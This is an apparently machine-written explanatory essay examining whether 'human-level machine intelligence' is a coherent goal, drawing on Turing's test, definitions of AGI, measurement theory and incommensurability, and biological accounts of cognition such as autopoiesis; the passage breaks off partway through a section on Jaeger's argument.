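# Is human-level machine intelligence a coherent target? Task performance, living cognition and the search for a common scale

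## What "human-level" claims, and the argument that it makes no sense

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to perform as well as people on a stated set of tasks. A task here is a situation with a standard of success that someone can state before anyone attempts it, such as winning a chess game or adding two numbers correctly. The term covers only results, so a machine can be human-level on a set of tasks however it works inside, and whether or not it understands or feels anything.

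The idea of human-level machine intelligence has guided much research in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and AI companies now describe their products by how close they come to it. Some biologists, philosophers and computer scientists argue that the idea makes no sense because people and machines cannot be placed on a single scale. If they are right, claims that a machine has reached human level, or that machines will by a given year, are neither true nor false.

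### From the imitation game to AGI

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first well-known test of this goal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

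Because the players communicate by typed messages, their bodies don't affect the result. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also noticed that the game favours people. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass for a man even if it did something that should be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. Turing granted that this objection was very strong, but answered that it doesn't apply to a machine that plays well. Success is therefore informative, but failure could mean either that the machine doesn't think or that it thinks differently from people.

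In 2005 the American AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" instead of Turing's game. Real human-level AI, he argued, would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted this idea as their practical goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each. The share of jobs machines could do would then measure progress, he wrote in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so his test covers the physical work that Turing's game leaves out.

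Nilsson later changed the requirement from actually automating jobs to being able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, reports the change and suggests giving the machine a vocational exam for every important job. It adds that probably no single person could pass them all. A machine that did would match a whole workforce of specialists, which is much more than matching one human being. Surveys that ask AI researchers for forecasts use a related term, "high-level machine intelligence", which is also defined in terms of doing people's work.

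Most people now call human-level machine intelligence artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term refers to a machine that is competent at many kinds of task, though people define that competence differently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects about twenty definitions of AGI and related terms. In an early one, from 1997, Mark Gubrud described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace it almost anywhere in industry or war. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Adams and colleagues, writing for a small community organised around AGI, aimed at the broad range of general intelligence found in people. They contrasted this with successes in one field, such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy* but would have needed substantial reprogramming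 to work in a call centre.

By September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was suggesting that AGI had arrived, or was close, with its model Astra. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* that month, Musser found that the meaning of "AGI" had shifted and that many people now use it for machines that surpass people. He points out that generality and level of ability are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, also separates the two, arguing that people are not general intelligences, so a machine could match them without being general.

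### Human-level and human-like

Turing's game combines two properties that later writers separate, human-level and human-like intelligence. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a system human-level if it matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task, and human-like if its errors, uncertainty and spread of answers are similar to those of humans. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines the terms by process instead, so that a human-level system thinks as well as people do and a human-like system thinks in the way they do.

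IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had the first property without the second. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) explains that Deep Blue used specialised hardware to search through possible continuations, scored positions with rules crafted by human experts, and took opening moves and endgames from a database. In a 1958 passage that MIRI quotes, Allen Newell and his co-authors had imagined a chess device that would be "as the wheel to the human leg", excellent at the job but no help in understanding how people think.

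Conversely, a machine that added the way people do, but forgot to carry more often than most of them, would be human-like at arithmetic and below human level. One of Turing's specimen answers contains this kind of mistake. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The right answer is 105721, and a person would make this mistake by forgetting to carry a one.

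Much of the evidence that critics bring against the human-level target is about how closely machines resemble people. But a difference in how a machine works counts against its being human-level only if some further premise connects the way it works to the level it reaches.

### The argument

The objection can be stated as four premises and a conclusion. It claims that no common unit can measure both people and machines, a problem usually called incommensurability.

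(P1) "Human-level" names a point on a scale on which people and machines both have a place.

(P2) Human cognition is by nature part of how a living organism keeps itself going.

(P3) Machines are measured on success at tasks that someone else has set.

(P4) Nothing measures both on one scale.

(C) So "human-level machine intelligence" names no point that a machine could reach or miss.

This is a reconstruction from several authors. None of them states the whole of it, and some would reject parts.

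P1 describes how people use the phrase. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reproduce several definitions, including those the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 2010. He starts with AI at least as intelligent as an average human, moves on to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and ends with AI as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. This puts mice, people and machines on a single scale, where distances are supposed to be meaningful. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". This doesn't count against P1, because the human level can be arbitrary and still be a point on the scale.

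P2 draws on the study of living cognition, which treats perceiving, learning and acting as part of how an organism keeps itself alive. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) grounds the agency of organisms in autopoiesis, their ability to manufacture themselves, and counts this as the first of three fundamental differences between organisms and algorithms. It also proposes renaming the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

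P3 concerns where the standard of success comes from. A benchmark, the usual kind of AI test, scores a system against answers chosen by its curators or hired annotators. Ying and colleagues gave 30 items from each of nine benchmarks to a pool of 117 people, whose responses matched the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A machine with a perfect score on that test would have disagreed with people's responses more often than not. The nine tests deal largely with matters of judgement, such as humour and morality, so the figures do not apply to mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who set the problem.

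The conclusion depends most on P4, and the support for P4 is mixed. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) holds that nature contains "a diversity of intelligences" and no single scale. Animals that live where vision is nearly useless, for instance, have a highly developed intelligence about smells. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human" fixes no reference point, so "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

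Canaan and colleagues use games to argue for something close to P4, that no fair contest between a person and a machine could ever settle whether the machine has human-level intelligence. One example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that played the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat two professionals in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from the areas that the game hides from every player. Its developers then required it to move a camera around the map, much as a person must, and it lost a live match to one of the two. A single match cannot show that the camera made the difference. Even if it did, each set of conditions produced a definite result. The case lacks a rule for deciding which conditions are fair, and that is a weaker finding than P4.

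The conclusion follows from P1 and P4 alone. P2 and P3 are reasons for believing P4, but P4 does not follow automatically from them, because one yardstick can measure two things that differ in nature and origin. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, came closest to asserting C outright. In a 1976 book, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, he called intelligence meaningless without a frame of reference and dismissed arguments over whether machines may surpass people in general intelligence as "ill-framed and therefore sterile". Others stop short of asserting C. Canaan and colleagues, for example, allow that "human-level" would mean something for a being very close to human in body, mind and social setting.

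### Incoherent, impossible or unwise

If the target is incoherent, nothing would count as reaching it or falling short of it. Calling it impossible means that the target is clear enough but machines cannot reach it. Nobody can consistently say both, since only a meaningful target can be out of reach. Weizenbaum respected this distinction and directed his verdict both at people who affirm that machines may surpass us and at people who deny it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* makes an impossibility claim in its subtitle, which says that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents". This treats agency as a definite property that organisms have and machines lack. A writer who concludes from this that "machines will never reach human level" has relied on P1 and cannot also assert C.

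In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody dated 1 April, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) mock both positions by replacing intelligence with size. One of their seven mock proofs is that the human body is too complex to understand, so nobody could build a machine as large. Another is that "human-level largeness" might mean height, volume, weight or some stranger quantity, so predictions of human-sized machines are "not even wrong". The parody works because a cargo ship is bigger than a person on every ordinary measure, and when the measures agree it hardly matters that there are many. It also weakens the first reason in *The Relativity of AGI*, since people vary in height too, yet "taller than any person" is still clear. The parody is less effective against P4, which is the claim that cognition has no measure that applies to both people and machines, as height and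 weight apply to both people and ships.

A target can also be coherent, reachable and a poor thing to aim at. That is the case Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make about AGI. They describe six "traps" that AI research had already fallen into and that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: a shared word hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to experiments whose claims nothing could refute.
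- Presuming value-neutrality: definitions that look purely technical contain political and ethical choices about which abilities matter.
- Goal lottery: luck and commercial incentives, rather than merit, decide which goals win.
- Generality debt: appeals to a tool's generality postpone decisions about what it is for. The authors count eight senses of "generality" in machine learning.
- Normalized exclusion: many of the communities and disciplines that AGI would affect have no part in shaping it.

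All of this could be true even if the target is meaningful. The authors cite December 2024 press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check whether that target had been met, but they question whether such a goal leads to the most useful products, or to any real agreement about what AI is for.

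They recommend that the field pursue more goals, make them more specific, and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might remove the traps, but answer that the term is too hyped for careful definition to fix, and that AGI appeals because it offers the whole field one vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. If the field must have a single goal, they would choose benefiting human beings. The paper argues from examples and does not measure how much AGI talk worsens problems that predate it. Still, its advice does not depend on C, and someone who rejects every premise of the incommensurability argument could accept it.

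The next topic is what comparing two things requires, because P1 and P4 depend on it. P2 raises the questions of whether human thinking really is bound up with staying alive and whether a machine could come to have what organisms have. The question of what equal scores show about unlike minds tests P3. The report then applies the premises to definitions of general intelligence. Definitions that leave humans out are attempts to avoid relying on P1, while those that list the tasks people can do assume P3 and must specify whose tasks count. Scales that use people as the yardstick work only if P4 is false. Definitions based on speed of learning challenge P3, because they measure how a system learns a new task as well as whether it succeeds.

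## What it takes to compare two things on one scale

P1 places people and machines on one scale and treats the human level as a point on it. The strength of this claim depends on the kind of scale, because some scales only rank things while others also measure how far apart they are.

### Order, distance and proportion

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure a sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science took up the question in 1932 and was still divided when it issued its final report in 1940. One member objected that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause was meaningless, not just false, until somebody explained what it would mean to add two sensations. The incommensurability argument is the same kind of objection, applied to human-level intelligence.

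The American psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measuring means assigning numerals to things by a consistent rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The simplest kind uses numbers as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three carry more information:

| Scale | What the numbers tell | Changes that lose no information | Example |
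|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which thing has more | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight |

Changing the units can show whether a comparison is true of the things measured or only of the numbers on one scale. The number of degrees doubles between 30 and 60 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 86 and 140. The doubling comes only from where zero is on the Celsius scale.

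Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, though he thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales. In his 1959 version of the table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, raw scores are ordinal and standardised scores are listed under interval scales with a question mark. If he was right, these scales can't support some definitions of advanced AI. Chalmers's comparison of advanced AI with people and mice, for example, requires equal intervals, while "at least as intelligent as an average human" requires only an order.

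### Building a scale where there was none

There is not yet an agreed scale of intelligence that covers both people and machines, but that doesn't show that one is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that Aristotle classed hotness with justice and health, as a quality that things could have more or less of but never in equal degree. Temperature is now a standard example of a measurable quantity.

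People can tell by touch that one thing is hotter than another, which gives a rough order. A thermometer ties that order to the visible volume of a fluid such as mercury, and its maker marks off equal amounts of expansion as equal degrees. But the relative expansion rates of different fluids change with temperature, so two thermometers with different fluids can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal differences of temperature" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a standard fluid. The Kelvin scale has a zero that isn't arbitrary, so it gives ratios as well as differences.

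Realists about measurement reply that it can't be only a matter of convention. Different methods often give similar results, and newer methods tend to be more accurate than older ones. Both facts make sense if the instruments respond to something that was there before anyone measured it.

A common scale of intelligence would also need a chosen standard, which is not an objection in itself. Different methods of measuring intelligence would also have to agree, as they do for temperature, and some critics doubt that mental tests have achieved this even for people. Joel Michell accuses psychometricians, who design mental tests, of making no serious attempt to find out whether the attributes they study are quantities at all. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that statistical models of test answers are based on the hypothesis that an attribute is a quantity, which is then tested against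 evidence.

A further difficulty is that a scale may not keep its meaning when it is extended to new kinds of object. The American physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to apply it. On this view, length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly two concepts. He allowed them to share a name as long as the two methods agree, within experimental error, where they overlap. Most philosophers found this too strict as a theory of meaning. Hasok Chang, whose book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) follows the history of the thermometer, keeps a milder version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, he turns it into a theory of how a concept's meaning extends to new domains. Giving a machine an intelligence test designed for people is an extension of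 this kind. Bridgman would advise checking that the score correlates with the same things in machines as in people before using the same word for both.

Horsepower was an easier case because weight, height and time were already measurable, so the Scottish engineer James Watt only had to choose a unit. In the late eighteenth century he wanted to tell buyers how many horses a steam engine could replace. He set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, the rate of work that lifts 33,000 pounds by one foot every minute. Horses vary in strength, but that no longer mattered once Watt had fixed the figure. Anyone who worries that people vary too much to serve as a standard could fix a figure in the same way. It also didn't matter that a horse is a living animal and an engine burns coal. But horsepower compares horses with engines only by their rate of work, and doesn't cover a horse's other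 abilities, such as finding its way home.

### No common unit, but still a ranking

The Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek school of mathematics and philosophy, first used the idea of incommensurability to describe the side and diagonal of a square. No length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Two lengths that lack a common measure in this sense can still be ranked by size. The diagonal is longer than the side, and modern mathematics puts both on the single scale of real numbers.

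Philosophers of value have used "incommensurable" in several ways. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two things incomparable if no positive relation such as "better", "worse" or "equally good" holds between them. Joseph Raz uses both words for pairs in which neither thing is better and the two are not equal. The incommensurability argument uses "incommensurable" in Chang's sense.

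Her distinction leaves a gap in the argument. The judges of an essay competition can rank the entries without a unit of essay quality. If people and machines merely lack a common unit, Chalmers's mouse comparison fails, but a machine could still be better than most people at something. The argument's conclusion follows only if P4 means that people and machines are incomparable.

Ruth Chang holds that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", a respect in which one thing is better or worse than another. One stick can be greater than another in length and smaller in mass, but it makes no sense to call it greater without specifying a respect. She holds that claims of incomparability need a covering consideration too. Two careers may be incomparable in how well they would make a life go but easy to compare in economic security. On her view, the claims "machines have reached human level"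 and "people and machines are incomparable" are both incomplete unless they specify the respect being compared.

Some philosophers, including Raz and James Griffin, think a bare term such as "value" can supply the respect in which two things are compared. They might say that human life has more value than good food. Ruth Chang's counterexample is a doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. The doctor has not misjudged the value of life, because what matters in living a life is a balance of several things. Chang concludes that an abstract ranking always depends on some fuller idea of what matters. "General intelligence" can also be a bare term, naming a group of abilities without specifying how much each one counts.

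A comparison can also fail because the chosen respect doesn't apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither more nor less tasty than a dream, since neither has a taste. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable and distinguish them from incomparable pairs, where the respect applies to both things but there is no ranking between them.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual case for real incomparability starts from an example by Raz. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument:

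1. A is neither better nor worse than B in some respect.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A in that respect.
3. A+ is not better than B in that respect.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The last step works because if A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. So none of the three familiar relations holds between A and B.

Critics have offered other explanations of the same judgements. One career may be better, though the chooser does not know which. Or "better" may be vague, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the reasoning cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability. Gustafsson (2013) also thinks the reasoning fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, but he rejects the principle behind John Broome's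 claim that all supposed incomparability is vagueness.

Ruth Chang herself accepts steps 1 to 4 but denies that they establish incomparability. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". They were creative in such different ways that neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative, but they are still comparable. To support this, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. She argues that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

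### A person and a machine with uneven scores

Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on each of three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and long-term memory. A machine scores 90 in mathematics, 85 in general knowledge and 20 in memory. These figures are made up, but published profiles of AI systems are similarly uneven.

One set of scores dominates another if it is at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Dominance produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The machine and the person are unranked because neither set of scores dominates the other. If the machine improves slightly, say from 20 to 25 on memory, it is better than it was but still unranked against the person.

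To rank them, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. With equal weights, the machine gets (90 + 85 + 20) ÷ 3 = 65, and the person, who scores 60 on every ability, gets 60. If memory counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the machine gets 22.5 + 21.25 + 10 = 53.75, and the person still gets 60. When mathematics and general knowledge share the remaining weight equally, the machine leads as long as memory counts for less than about 41 per cent. People who weight memory anywhere between 25 and 40 per cent would therefore all rank the machine first, even though they disagree about the exact weights.

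A weighted total also assumes that a gain of ten marks means the same at the bottom of a test as at the top. If the scores are only ordinal, nothing supports that assumption, and any change that keeps their order is allowed. For example, taking the square root of every score preserves each test's ranking, but the equally weighted averages become 7.73 for the machine and 7.75 for the person, so the machine loses its lead. Stevens considered averages of ordinal scores strictly improper, but tolerated them because they often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use Stevens's classification of scales to guide statistical software ignore both old criticisms and decades of newer work. Their objection is a fair warning against applying the classification as a set of strict rules, but it doesn't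 settle which of the two averages to believe.

"At least human-level" has a clear meaning that avoids these problems. A machine is at least human-level on the three tests if it scores 60 or more on each. Taking square roots of the scores doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the order of scores within each test. The result doesn't depend on the weights either. A machine that matches or beats the person on every test has a total at least as high under any non-negative weights, while one that falls short on any test has a lower total when that test gets all the weight.

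The requirement is strict. A machine with scores of 100, 100 and 59 would fail it, and the longer the list of abilities, the easier it is to fail. A single mark can also change the result. The person dominates a machine that scores 60, 60 and 20, but a machine that scores 61, 60 and 20 is unranked against the same person. Ruth Chang says that such a small change cannot make two comparable things incomparable. It seems more reasonable to conclude that dominance is a cautious test than that one extra mark in mathematics has made a comparison impossible.

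Two people often can't be ranked against each other either. Someone with scores of 75, 50 and 60 ranks neither above nor below the person who scores 60 throughout, because one score is higher and another is lower. An uneven profile is therefore no sign of a special barrier between humans and machines, but it does mean that a machine can reach human level without ever being equal to a human. If the machine's memory improves to 60 while its other scores stay the same, it becomes at least human-level with 90, 85 and 60, and is already far ahead of the person in two of the three abilities.

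### Vague borders and contested words

Even with a list of tests, someone may ask whether a score of 59 is close enough to 60 to count as a match. This is vagueness, a much smaller problem than incomparability. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs doesn't settle it, but plenty of heads are clearly one or the other.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People can disagree about where the region begins, so for part of the drive there may be no definite answer to whether the car has arrived. Even so, Los Angeles is clearly outside the region and the middle of San Francisco is clearly inside it. "The Bay Area" is also a precise enough destination for someone leaving Los Angeles, but a driver who has reached San Jose needs an address.

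Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, thinks "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022. ChatGPT, released that year, was not human-level in most ways, but it was general in a way that earlier AI had not been. The term's vague boundary explains only part of this example. ChatGPT had reached the target in generality while remaining far from it in other ways, whereas a car on a single road can't be both at its destination and far away. The driving comparison works well for one ability, or for several with agreed weights, but it doesn't help choose the weights, and that choice made the person and the machine in the earlier example hard to rank.

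That choice may be a lasting source of disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers will always apply differently, because using them means both describing a thing and judging its worth. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "intelligence" has several marks of such a concept: it expresses approval, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and rival camps know that they are rivals. He leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the camps recognise a shared model example. He uses the partial fit only to predict that further evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself. He notes that the argument over a 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in a language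 model fits this pattern, since people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The family based on task performance supported the claim, three others did not, and the family based on economic effects was inconclusive without data on whether machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the results can't be used to judge the newest systems. They do show that the same claim can pass or fail on the same evidence, depending on the definition. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, likewise find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values.

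Disagreeing about what "intelligence" means is different from having no scale to measure it on. If one person gives memory a third of the weight and another gives it half, both can work out a total, and each total is correct for its weights. More test results will not settle which weights to use. For that, they need a reason to prefer one total, such as wanting to know which jobs a machine could do.

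### How much of P1 stands

For a single task, P1 is true. When a person and a machine sit the same arithmetic test, their scores fall on at least an ordinal scale, and the average person's score is a point on it. For a list of tasks, "human-level" is a boundary that a machine crosses when it matches the human score on every task. It becomes a point only if someone also gives the tasks weights and provides a reason to trust the intervals between scores. For intelligence in general, with no list and no weights, P1 fails because there is not yet a definition of what to compare.

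The arithmetic test also refutes P4 if P4 means that people and machines can't be ranked together on any scale. A defender of P4 can appeal to noncomparability and reply that task success is the wrong respect in which to compare them. On this view, organisms engage in cognition and machines do not, so asking how much cognition a machine has is like asking how tasty the number four is. Whether this reply works depends on P2.

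## Cognition as part of staying alive

P2 holds that human cognition is by nature part of how a living organism keeps itself going. On a weak reading, human cognition arose from life and still depends on it. Brains evolved in animals that had to find food and avoid predators, and a brain without oxygen soon stops thinking. This reading leaves open whether cognition could exist without life. On a strong reading, being alive is part of what cognition is, just as having been married is part of being a widow, so nothing could perceive, learn or think unless it had a life of its own to maintain.

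Hardly anyone disputes the weak reading. Only the strong reading would justify the claim that machines have no cognition to measure, just as the number four has no taste. The best support for that reading comes from biologists and philosophers whose accounts of cognition start with single cells rather than people.

### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", to name what they thought all living things have in common. An autopoietic system makes its own parts, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings.

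A bacterium does this through three linked processes. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. These molecules fold and assemble into working parts only in the closely regulated fluid inside the cell. The cell's membrane maintains the fluid's composition by letting nutrients in and waste out, and the membrane is made of molecules that metabolism produced. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) takes this description from the biochemist Hofmeyr, who noticed that it contains a "starting problem": none of the three processes can begin unless the other two are already running. New cells avoid this problem by inheriting all three from a parent cell.

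Biologists call this circular dependence organisational closure. For example, a cell's enzymes together speed up the reactions that make more enzymes. The closure applies only to how the parts produce one another, since the cell must keep taking in energy and matter. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter passes through it, but it doesn't make the wick or the wax. A tree uses carbon from the air to build itself, whereas a car burns its fuel and expels the remains.

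Autopoiesis explains why sugar matters to a bacterium. The cell uses sugar for energy and as material for rebuilding itself, and falls apart if the supply stops for long enough. But autopoiesis doesn't explain why a bacterium swims towards more sugar, because self-production either continues or stops, and it continues in both weak and strong sugar solutions. Maturana and Varela didn't think this was a gap, because they originally regarded purposes as something an observer reads into an organism.

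### Better and worse conditions

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) filled the gap with a second property, adaptivity. An adaptive organism monitors its self-production and regulates it according to whether conditions are getting better or worse, so it can respond before its survival is in danger.

A bacterium can find its way up a sugar gradient even though it can't steer. It swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually moves up the gradient. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) uses this example to show where standards of better and worse come from. He writes that the bacterium swims up the gradient because sucrose is food for it and more food is better than less. He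 concludes that something needs adaptivity as well as bare autopoiesis to be recognisably alive.

Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the metabolism it regulates, though both belong to one integrated organism. They argue that movement can develop into open-ended, complex behaviour only with a nervous system. Bacteria already show some of this decoupling. The receptors of *E. coli* detect a chemical itself rather than the benefit of consuming it, and in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it can barely use as food.

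This decoupling fits the weak reading of P2 better than the strong one. The sensing system exists because it helped earlier bacteria feed, but it works the same way when there is nothing to eat. If more complex behaviour requires more decoupling, the most sophisticated cognition should be the easiest to describe without mentioning metabolism.

### Sense-making

Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) builds the idea of sense-making on autopoiesis and adaptivity. An organism makes sense of its surroundings by responding to some things as good for it and others as bad. Sucrose has the same chemical structure whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only in relation to organisms that can live on it. Jaeger and colleagues give an example of how organisms in the same physical medium can face different problems. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, has to drill its way through water as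 if through syrup, while a porpoise is hardly affected by the water's viscosity and needs a streamlined body instead.

In *Could all life be sentient* (2025), Thompson states the life–mind continuity thesis, which holds that the concepts needed to explain life (individuality, agency, sense-making and value) are also needed to explain mental phenomena. He treats feeling as a separate question, because an organism can respond to a stimulus without experiencing it as pleasant or unpleasant.

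The continuity thesis comes closest in this literature to the strong reading of P2, but falls slightly short of it. Even if nobody can explain the minds of living things without talking about value and agency, it wouldn't follow that only living things can have value and agency, or that every mind needs the same explanation. A defender of the strong reading has to show that these features can't exist without life.

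Not everyone who explains cognition through bodies and environments ties it so closely to life. *Living systems*, a critique of this tradition, covers only theories that center on autopoiesis. It leaves out philosophers such as Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, who explain cognition by the continuous interaction of organism and environment without relying on self-production. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), who work within the tradition, themselves describe its later ideas as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps departures from it.

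### The brain as a regulator of the body

P2 is about human cognition, so its defenders also need evidence about human brains. Much of that evidence comes from the study of allostasis, the brain's predictive regulation of the body. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988 as an alternative to homeostasis, in which the body keeps quantities such as temperature near fixed values by correcting errors after they occur. Sterling, a neuroscientist, argues that correcting errors is often too slow and wasteful, and that an efficient brain predicts what the body will need and prepares for it. Blood pressure, for example, has no single correct value. It falls during sleep and rises for exertion, sometimes before the exertion begins.

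The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett compares this process to running a budget. The brain manages the body's water, salt and glucose, using them when the effort is likely to be worthwhile and saving them when it isn't. In her view this is the brain's most important job, and thinking, feeling and perceiving all serve it. An emotion, for example, is partly the brain's interpretation of signals from the body. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* quotes a similar view from the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who describes the evolution of the nervous system as the extension of an animal's control "further and further into the world".

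The research on allostasis makes the weak reading more than the obvious point that dead brains don't think. If Barrett is right, the body's needs affect human thought from moment to moment by changing what people notice and how much effort they think a problem is worth.

The obvious objection is that a trait's purpose or origin may differ from the trait itself. Human hands evolved in animals that used them to climb and gather food, but a piano teacher can judge a pupil's hands at the keyboard without mentioning either. Similarly, memory may have evolved because it helped animals find food again, but psychologists can study how many words people remember from a list and what makes them forget. The objection applies to present functions as well as origins. A navigator works to get the cargo delivered, but someone can check the navigator's calculation of the ship's position without knowing what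 the cargo is.

### Jaeger's argument

Johannes Jaeger, the biologist and philosopher who wrote *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, has an argument that tries to avoid this objection. It concerns what an agent must be able to do before it can solve any problem, so it doesn't rely on where cognition came from. Put together from that paper and the longer one he wrote with colleagues, it runs as follows:

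1. Organisms make and repair themselves.
2. Because they have to work to stay in existence, they have goals of their own, and the most basic goal is to stay alive.
3. The world doesn't present organisms with defined problems. They must first settle what is relevant, and only something with goals of its own can do that.
4. An algorithm works on a problem that someone has already defined, towards a goal that someone else has set.
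5. Cognition requires goals of one's own and the ability to settle what is relevant.
6. So algorithms, and the machines that run them, can imitate cognition but don't have it.

The claim that organisms make and repair themselves is secure for ordinary cells but less clear for borderline cases such as viruses, which can't reproduce without a host cell's machinery. The other steps are more open to dispute.

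#### Goals of one's own

Jaeger argues that organisms have goals because they can die. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because the bacterium can die. A program can be stored, deleted and reloaded repeatedly without affecting how well it runs, so in his view nothing is good or bad for it. Jaeger and colleagues describe self-manufacture as a minimum standard of right action: "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive."

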